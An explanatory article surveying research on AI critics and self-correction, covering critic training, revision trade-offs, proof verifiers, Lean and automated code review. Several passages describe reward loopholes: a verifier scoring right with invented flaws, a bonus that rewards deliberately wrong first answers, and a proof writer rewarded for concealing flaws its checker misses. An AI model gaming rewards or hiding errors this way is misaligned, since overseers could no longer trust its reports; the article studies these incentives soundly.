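When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was beginning to integrate similar critics into the process of rating ChatGPT's answers. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They instead built a reviewer that can search an entire codebase and run the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent of this general kind caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had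 found before accepting a code change and 64.2% of those found afterwards.

### Trained critics since CriticGPT

Much of the later research replaces human raters with an automatic reward. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a code critic by giving its critiques to a second model, which revised the code. The critic earned a reward if the revised code passed all the tests. This avoids having to judge the critique directly.

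Training had two stages. In the first, a model used the results of running the code to write critiques, and the critic learned to imitate them without seeing those results. In the second, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and training favoured those that led to working code more often than the others. If all the critiques succeeded or all failed, the critic learned nothing from that program.

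On a set of difficult programming problems, the results after one revision were:

| Critic | Solutions that pass | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| After the first stage | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| After both stages | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The last column shows the damage caused by bad criticism. After the first stage, the critic helped fix more programs than the untrained model did, but it also led the reviser to break more than a third of the programs that already worked. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about one in nine. With three rounds of criticism and revision, 15.2% of solutions passed. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with.

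This reward measures whether a critique helps a model revise code. It doesn't directly check whether each objection is true, so the critic isn't penalized for inventing a bug if the reviser ignores it. A person reading the same critique would still have to investigate the false objection. *Critique-RL* (2025) addresses part of this problem by training the critic in two stages. The first rewards it for correctly judging whether an answer is right, and the second rewards it for helping to improve the answer. The second stage also continues to train the critic to judge correctly, because a critic rewarded only for improvements can become too lenient or too aggressive.

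Researchers have also used criticism to improve models that write code, which is a different goal from helping a person judge code. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics on critiques written by Claude Opus 4.6 and had them advise larger coding agents every five or ten steps. The advice raised six agents' solve rates on a standard set of software problems by 5.6% to 16.0%. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a single model both to write code and to judge solutions. It scored 2.4 points higher on a coding test than a model trained only to write code, but a model trained only on critiques did worse than the one trained only to write code.

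McAleese and colleagues had hoped that models could take over planting bugs, and that the resulting bugs would resemble natural errors more closely. Later experiments on training models to *repair* code suggest that this is difficult. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a model simply prompted to insert bugs settled into superficial one-line changes. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), Choi, Kaya and colleagues rewarded a model for planting bugs that it then had trouble fixing. The bugs became difficult but unrealistic, and the model got better at fixing artificial bugs but worse at fixing those written by people. Rewarding similarity to a small set of real bugs, and mixing those bugs into the repair training, raised the average repair rate by seven percentage points over the original method.

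Tests can't supply a reward for essays, advice and other work that has no single correct answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards that use a model as judge instead. For the first, the judge scores the critique alone, on qualities such as being specific, important and faithful to the text. For the second, it judges only whether the revised answer is better than the original. A critic could do well on the first with convincing advice that doesn't help, and on the second with a poor critique that happened to precede a good revision. For the third, the judge reads the original, the critique and the revision together, and decides whether the critique identified a real weakness that the revision then fixed.

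Another approach compares the critique with one written by a person. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains general-purpose reward models with human critiques, uses GPT-5.5 to break each human critique into a checklist and match the model's claims to it. The score is 2M / (a + h), where a is the number of claims the model makes, h is the number the person makes, and M is the number that match. A critique with four claims that matches three of a person's four points scores 0.75. Adding eight unmatched claims lowers the score to 0.375, so the critic can't raise its score just by objecting to everything. But the measure penalises correct objections that the person missed, which are the kind CriticGPT was meant to provide.

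## Models that review and revise their own answers

CriticGPT wrote its criticism for people, and many later critics wrote theirs for a second model. A model can also criticise its own answer and then rewrite it. This needs no special training or second model, but no person or other model checks its objections before it acts on them.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested a simple version of this loop:

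1. The model answers a request.
2. It reads its answer and writes feedback, following examples in which the feedback points to a particular weakness and proposes a change.
3. It rewrites the answer, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in view.

The model repeats the second and third steps up to four times, or stops sooner if it decides the answer is good enough. In one example, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. In its feedback, it described the loop as slow and recommended the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it then used in the revised program.

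The researchers tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average improvement of about 20 points. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and its score for working 20 to 30 given concepts into a text rose from 15% to 45%. The largest reported gain, 49.2 points for conversational replies, exaggerates the change. Evaluators preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%, and the gain is the difference between these two shares of the same vote. If revision had made no difference, each share would have been 50%.

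Specific feedback helped most when ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to express the opposite sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback. The scores for speeding up code were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

On school mathematics, none of the models gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good, although about 25% of all its solutions were wrong. Even if every solution it questioned was wrong, it caught only about a quarter of its errors. This doesn't show that ChatGPT favoured its own work, because it might have approved the same solutions from someone else. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five points.

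### Why revision often made answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without any outside information. The models answered questions, wrote a review of each answer, and then answered again. Most of them became less accurate:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
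|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per test, so a two-point difference is four questions. The larger falls are too big to dismiss as a few questions. In the multiple-choice common-sense test, the wrong options often looked relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer pushed it to switch to another option.

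Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never changed a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, so a program that guessed twice among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers and reach 87.9%. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from telling the model which answers were wrong.

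A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. In *Self-Refine*'s test with 20 to 30 concepts, the first prompt did not clearly require the model to include all of them, but the feedback pointed out any that were missing. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, and revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first answers covered 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

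The type of task explains some of the remaining difference. A model can check whether a text contains a given word, and many rewrites can make a reply friendlier or a program easier to read. A wrong step in a calculation is harder to notice, and changing a correct answer to a mathematics problem nearly always makes it wrong. Both papers found that models rarely improved their mathematics without outside help.

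Revision also takes more computation than answering once. Huang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should use the same number of responses to generate independent answers and take the most common one. In their test on school mathematics, three copies of a model that criticised one another over two rounds scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### When revision produces a net gain

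Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right answers it spoils. Take the critic from the first section's example, with 80% recall and a 20% false alarm rate. Suppose that the model rewrites every answer the critic flags, and that this fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged right ones. For 1,000 answers, the results are:

| | 600 right at first | 900 right at first |
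|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 160 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 | 180 |
| Right answers spoiled | 60 | 90 |
| Right after revision | 700 | 850 |

The same procedure raises accuracy by ten points in the first case and lowers it by five in the second. As before, let p be the share of answers that are wrong, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. Let s be the share of flagged wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

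p·r·s − (1 − p)·f·d

and revision produces a net gain when

(r·s) / (f·d) > (1 − p) / p.

The left side is the repair rate among all wrong answers divided by the spoiling rate among all right ones. In the example it is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, so revision breaks even when 80% of the answers are right at first, or four for every wrong one. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates the effect of self-correction into the same four rates. This is useful because a low s means the reviser needs to be better, while a high f means the critic needs to be more careful.

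The condition is harder to meet for good models. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that if 95% of first answers are right, revision raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils. A revision that spoils more than one in nineteen right answers will lower accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often a model repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. In the first round of the school-mathematics test, GPT-4's score fell from 191 out of 200 to 183. It had nine wrong answers to repair, so Reitich calculates that it spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. When the researchers stopped it from revising right answers, its score rose from 191 to 195, which means it repaired four wrong ones.

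Outside evidence can improve these rates. A failed test shows that a program is wrong and often suggests why, and a calculator or search engine can check a claim that the model would otherwise judge from memory. But evidence that an answer is wrong may not be enough to repair it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) notes that if a checker flags an error about an obscure fact the model never learned, but doesn't supply the correct value, the model has almost no chance of guessing it. The checker can then catch a larger share of errors without making the model's answers more accurate.

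Reading a less accurate model's solutions can make a model less accurate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading worked solutions by Mistral, which was less accurate on these problems. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed only 10 right answers to wrong ones.

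### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can try to teach a model to revise better by showing it examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that some models trained this way learned to leave their answers almost unchanged. Others learned to repair the mistakes in the training examples, but those mistakes came from an earlier version of the model, and the trained model made different ones.

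Success at correcting another model's errors is weak evidence that a model can correct its own. Training one model on pairs of wrong and right programs raised its success at repairing programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the model revised its own programs, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its own current mistakes. The simplest version rewards right answers on both attempts, but a model can do well on that reward by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. The researchers' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right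 answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

With α = 2, the model's reward is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones, and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one. The model could therefore get a higher reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. The bonus creates this incentive whenever α is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, but their results don't suggest that the model exploited it. On the mathematics test, first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

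SCoRe achieved a small net gain from revision. Before training, revising its answers lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between the 11.2-point loss and the 4.4-point gain.

Most of that improvement, 14.4 of the 15.6 points, came from making fewer right answers wrong. After training, revision made a right answer wrong on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, and corrected a wrong answer on 5.8%, up from 4.6%. On a programming test, better corrections mattered more. Revision fixed 15.2% of all programs after training, compared with 7.9% before.

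The benefit over ordinary training is even smaller. A model trained only to give good first answers solved 61.8% of the mathematics problems without revision, 2.6 points below SCoRe's final score. But combining revision with voting helped more than voting alone when both methods used 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent answers added 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and revising each once before the vote added 10.5.

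### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and often stop to question a step or try another method without being asked. This makes it hard to tell whether they improve because they correct more mistakes or because they make fewer.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found evidence for the second explanation. The researchers trained two smaller models on reasoning written by Qwen3-8B. Some of the examples corrected a wrong answer, while others only confirmed a right one. Changing the mix produced a gap of at most 1.7 points between the best and worst resulting models. Training on more reflection mainly made the first answer in their reasoning more accurate, and did little to help the models correct a wrong one.

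*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that reasoning models' checks after their first answer seldom helped. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. Errors that remain after a model's reasoning are probably the ones it finds hardest to notice, so these results don't show that its earlier checks were useless. The researchers also cut off some of the reasoning after a wrong answer and asked the model what had caused the error and what else it could try. This fuller reflection could correct some of the failed answers.

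*FoE* (2026) found that models corrected errors less well in later solutions to a problem than in their first. During a model's first solution, 67.1% of its responses to errors identified and fixed the error, while 32.4% were what the paper calls fake corrections. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct became more common than real corrections.

A separate request for a review can still help when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review and revise their answers without outside information. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much the effect varied:

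| Test | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

The figures for repaired and spoiled answers are percentages of all questions. In the logic test, the model had to choose values that made a formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Across the five models, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on this test and never spoiled more than 2.1% of the answers.

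The gain on expert knowledge is less impressive than it looks, because Haiku had so few right answers to lose that even a poor revision step could raise its score. It abandoned about three-quarters of those answers, which suggests that it was guessing again rather than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote among several answers, so voting might have been a better use of the extra computation.

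These results update the claim that models can't correct their own reasoning. Revision improved performance on every test when results were pooled across the five models. But the improvements were small for the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the expert questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100% on the logic formulas, where it had little left to correct.

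### Asking for faults can produce them

The wording of a request can lead a model to find faults in sound work. In one of the school-mathematics questions, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. The model replied that it had made a mistake and changed its answer to a wrong one.

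More neutral wording reduced the loss of accuracy in some cases but did not prevent it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo three versions of the request to review its answer. On the common-sense questions, its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 74.5% when they asked it to decide whether its answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems. It fell only to 81.5% both when they said the answer could be right or wrong and asked for serious problems, and when they asked the model to verify the answer and explain. For Llama 2, the request to verify reduced accuracy least in mathematics after one review but most on the common-sense questions.

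The revision procedure also matters. The untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points when Kumar and colleagues told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. With the *Self-Refine* procedure, it lost only 1.0 point on the same test. It corrected slightly fewer wrong answers, but it changed right answers to wrong ones on only 4.2% of the problems, compared with 15.8% before.

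A request can also affect work that the user shows the model much later. Many AI agents save notes about a user and read them at the start of each new session. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested whether a note about criticism in general would change how an agent judged a particular argument. The experiment had three steps:

1. A user describes a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a failed exam, and complains of having been reassured instead of corrected. The agent writes a note for future sessions.
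2. In a new session, the agent receives the note and a sound argument, with a request to comment briefly on it. The same model also reviews the argument without a note.
3. A Claude model reads each review and records whether it asserts a flaw, only raises a doubt, or treats the argument as sound. Only an asserted flaw counts as a false alarm.

Each agent wrote ten notes. The test used 40 arguments that two models had independently judged sound. Without a note, each of the five Claude models asserted a flaw in at most 4% of the arguments. With the notes, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. The rate also rose significantly for Sonnet 4.6, but only slightly for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

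One argument proposed a business strategy that would serve both existing and new customers. Without a note, Opus 4.7 praised the argument for rejecting a false choice between the two, although it called the evidence vague and the argument more suggestive than conclusive. With a note that included the words "Rigor over reassurance", it called the same move a straw man because nobody had proposed such a choice. Each of the ten notes led it to assert a flaw, but it did not assert one in any of the ten reviews without a note.

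As this example shows, the model already had reservations about some of the arguments. Part of the increase may come from the model stating minor doubts as definite flaws rather than inventing new objections. Another limitation is that a model decided which reviews asserted a flaw. A test with mathematical proofs avoided this by comparing the agents' grades with reference grades. The notes led all five Claude models to give fully correct proofs lower grades.

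Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Opus 4.7 missed 21.8% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 15.6%, and Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 84.0% of cases, up from 52.5%.

Liang and colleagues tested the demanding notes on sound arguments, strong proofs and the better of two poems. Those tests measure how much the notes increase false alarms, but not whether they help an agent catch more real errors. Even a large increase in recall might not make up for the false alarms. If one argument in ten were flawed, and an agent caught every flawed one but had a false alarm rate of 60.5%, only about 16% of the arguments it called flawed would actually be flawed.

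## Proof checkers trained not to invent errors

Training can also teach a critic to invent flaws. This is a particular risk with mathematical proofs, which a developer can't mark by comparing a final answer with a known one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The critic, called a verifier, describes any problems in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

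To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. The verifier then earned a reward for coming close to the mathematicians' scores. If the mathematician's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

### The right score for the wrong reason

This reward doesn't depend on the problems the verifier describes. Suppose the fifth step of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and a mathematician scores the proof 0. A verifier that objects to a correct second step and also gives a 0 earns the full reward. It might have guessed the score from the difficulty of the problem and then written a plausible objection to match.

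The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because a verifier that invents a serious flaw in a sound proof has to lower its score to match and so loses the reward.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second checker, the meta-verifier, which reviews the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians rated a set of these analyses, and the team trained the meta-verifier to predict their ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are spurious and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they are all real and justify the score. The verifier's new reward is

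R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms multiply, a correct score can't make up for spurious reasons. For a proof that a mathematician scored 0, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Verifier's analysis | Reward for score alone | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A real fatal flaw, score 0 | 1 | 1 |
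| A real fatal flaw and an invented one, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only invented flaws, score 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No flaws, score 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, the verifier loses its reward because its score is wrong. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, so it penalises invented flaws but not missed ones. A verifier that reports only one of three fatal flaws can still earn the full reward, so the training does little to encourage listing every flaw.

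With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and its scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the gain could come from objections that the meta-verifier wrongly accepted. The average also includes analyses that reported no flaws, which the meta-verifier accepts automatically, so it doesn't measure the share of objections that were correct. New ratings by mathematicians would be better evidence.

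### Rewarding a proof writer for admitting errors

The team used the verifier's scores to train a second model to write proofs. When this model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made the accuracy of the self-assessment part of its reward:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z).

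R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z, the reward for the self-assessment, is still R_score · R_meta, but the writer now has to match the verifier's score instead of a mathematician's.

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the writer receives a reward of 0.24 for accurately describing what is wrong and 0 for claiming that the proof is flawless. If the verifier scores the proof 1 and the writer's self-assessment is accurate, the reward is 1.

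This works only for errors that the verifier can find. Suppose the writer notices a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, so the verifier gives the proof 1. The writer then earns 1 if it doesn't mention the flaw, but only 0.76 if it gives itself a 0 and explains it.

The team's method of producing new training data has a similar weakness. In the last two rounds of training, models replaced the mathematicians who had labelled proofs. The verifier checked each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no reported problem, the proof counted as correct. A flawed proof whose error the verifier always missed would therefore enter the next round of training labelled as correct. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels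 agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no figure.

The finished system generated many proofs per problem, revised them in response to the verifier's objections, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians judged its best proofs fully correct on 20 of 24 problems from three competitions. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results show that the verifier's objections were useful for finding good proofs. They don't measure its false alarm rate, because the search can succeed even if the verifier rejects sound proofs, as long as one survives.

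### Tests with errors marked by experts

Researchers can use FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues' collection of expert-marked solutions, to measure both recall and false alarms. It covers medicine, surgery, science, mathematics, programming, American law and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammatical rules.

The experts' work varied by subject. In medicine, two clinicians reviewed each of GPT-4's answers to exam questions, most of them wrong, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician chose the official answer. In science, specialists edited deceptive solutions drafted by GPT-4 until the errors were subtle enough to fool a non-expert. In surgery, law and Lojban, at least two experts marked every sentence, and the tests left out sentences on which they did not agree enough. Leaving out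 disputed cases makes the answers more trustworthy, but a critic of ordinary work has to handle them too.

An extended version of the paper gives both kinds of mistake for models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini had these results:

| Subject | Flawed solutions rejected | Error correctly identified | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 78.1% | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| Science | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
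| Theorems | 98.9% | 74.7% | 23.2% |

In science, o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution, but it also rejected almost half of the sound ones. For about a third of the flawed solutions, it gave the right verdict but didn't identify the first error, which the test required for credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected a similar share of sound science solutions, 41.9%.

For comparison, one clinician rejected 44% of the flawed medical answers and 8% of the sound ones. The clinician identified the error in 34% of the flawed answers that the researchers used for this comparison. Newer models were better than o3-mini at identifying errors. The best model in each subject identified 80% of the errors in medicine, 87% in both theorems and Lojban, and 82% in both surgery and law.

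*Hard2Verify* uses harder mathematics and errors that arose naturally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the steps and judged 780 of them wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake.

The paper's main results combine the share of right steps that a critic accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects into an ordinary mean A and a harmonic mean H. Since the product of the two shares equals A · H, anyone can recover them as

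A ± √(A² − A · H).

For GPT-4.1, A is 56.2% and H is 24.7%, which gives shares of 98% and 14%. According to the paper, weak critics marked nearly every step as correct, so GPT-4.1 evidently accepted 98% of the right steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. For GPT-5, the shares are 94% and 79%. If GPT-5 also leaned towards approving steps, it caught 79% of the wrong steps and wrongly flagged 6% of the right ones.

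Critics scored higher on older tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* but 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an earlier test with mostly easier questions and solutions from weaker models.

### Results from 2026

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts mark 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. The experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because the first error is often an easily fixed slip in notation. They recorded such slips separately from the error that made the proof invalid.

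Critics then judged each proof and explained their verdict. Another model compared the explanation with the experts' notes, and its ratings agreed with people's 96.7% of the time. Having these notes makes its job easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which has to decide whether an objection is correct without them.

| Critic | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with an adequate reason | Sound proofs rejected |
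|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but it also rejected almost six times as many sound ones. If one proof in ten were flawed, about 28% of GPT-5.5's rejections would be right, compared with 54% of Claude's. When Claude rejected a flawed proof, its reasons were inadequate about 8% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. Explanations that missed part of what was wrong also counted as inadequate, so an inadequate reason wasn't always an invented one.

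These proofs were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had discarded any on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts were consistent, leaving the ones that looked plausible but might be wrong. The rates would probably be better on a random sample.

*AdvancedMathBench* also describes a smaller critic that Kong and colleagues trained with a reward for agreeing with the experts' notes. Most of the roughly 2,000 proofs with notes were flawed, which could have taught the critic to reject too much. So the team had models repair some of the flawed proofs and added about 1,200 repaired ones as examples of sound work. The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks. It scored 82.1 on a combined measure of its verdicts, substantially higher than GPT-5.5's score. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward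 rather than the repeated checks, or how good the critic's reasons were.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that on another set of proofs, 247 sound and 53 flawed, every model wrongly rejected more proofs than it wrongly accepted. With so few flawed proofs, the models had far fewer chances to accept one by mistake. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all of the sound proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the flawed proofs, or 53%, and Gemini 3.1 accepted none.

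### Checking a proof many times

Repeated checks, like CriticGPT's longer critiques, catch more errors but give the critic more chances to invent one. If a single objection is enough to reject a proof, and each check independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, then eight checks will reject 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, of sound proofs. Checks by the same model are not independent, so the increase in false rejections and the gain in recall would both be smaller.

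In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false alarms by changing what the critic reads. A model first rewrites the proof as a series of short modules, each stating its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks one module at a time, taking the earlier results as given. Finally, it reviews the objections and filters out those too minor to matter for the purpose at hand.

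In one example, a proof had established that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. This error is easy to miss in a long proof, but a critic that has to compare the stated assumption with how the argument uses it is more likely to notice.

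On *Hard2Verify*, with GPT-5.4 mini as the critic and up to eight checks, this method and a direct reading of the proof both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but this method raised fewer false objections. It also found more of the errors that authors had later corrected in their research papers. However, a model can repair or introduce an error while rewriting the proof. Barkallah and colleagues let the model compare the original and rewritten proofs and fix discrepancies, but this relies on the same model noticing them.

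### What Lean can settle

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, so nobody has to trust a critic on that point.

Lean can also help test some objections. Suppose a critic says that a proof's third step doesn't follow from its second. Someone can write "the second step implies the third" as a statement in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof of it, the implication holds, and the critic can only object that the author didn't explain it. If Lean accepts a proof that there is a counterexample, the critic is right. If nobody finds a proof either way, the objection remains open.

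Failing to prove a step in Lean is much weaker evidence that the step is wrong than a successful proof is that it is right. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label over 10,000 ordinary-language proofs as correct or incorrect, in order to train critics. In one audit, a judge disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. But of 30 sampled steps that the labelling process had classed as mathematical errors, the judge found 13 sound. Most of these had failed in Lean for formal reasons. A critic trained on such labels would learn to object to sound steps.

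Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone can therefore prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although this is false for ordinary subtraction. A statement's assumptions can also contradict one another, in which case any conclusion follows and the proof establishes nothing useful.

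A person still has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the original claim. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, and a critic can help by pointing out differences, but Lean can't be used to check whether those objections are right. Formal checking isn't yet practical for much current research. Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries lack many of the concepts modern mathematics uses, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance.

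## Automated review of pull requests

Most software teams review changes before accepting them, and language models now do part of this work. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows the lines to be added or removed (the diff). Reviewers comment on particular lines, the programmer replies or edits the code, and someone with permission merges the change into the shared code or closes the request.

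A review model usually starts when the pull request opens. Tools differ, but a thorough one works roughly as follows:

1. It reads the diff and the author's description.
2. It searches the repository, which is the project's full collection of files, for code that the change could affect.
3. It runs the program or its tests to check a possible bug.
4. It drops findings that seem doubtful or minor.
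5. It posts the rest as comments.

The second step matters because a change can look fine by itself. Suppose a function used to return an empty list when it found nothing, and now returns no value. Code in another file that loops over the result will crash, but a model that reads only the diff cannot detect this.

### One comment from change to verdict

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) follows a comment on a pull request to a library for writing Telegram chatbots. In this library, a keyboard is a list of rows, and each row is a list of buttons. The pull request added a check to reject keyboards with too many levels of lists. The check looked up `keyboard[0][0]`, the first button in the first row, to see whether it was itself a list.

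A human reviewer pointed out that the code had not yet checked that the rows were lists. Calling `check_keyboard_type([1])` would therefore crash, because the number 1 has no first item. OpenAI's Codex reviewed the same change and raised the same objection, adding that `[]` and `[[]]` would also crash the function, which should return False instead.

The researchers had turned the human comment into a test that calls the function with `[1]` and requires it to return False. They gave Codex's comment to a coding agent, whose revision passed the test, so Codex got credit for the objection. But the test doesn't cover the other two inputs, and an empty keyboard might be legitimate, so part of Codex's comment could be wrong without affecting the verdict.

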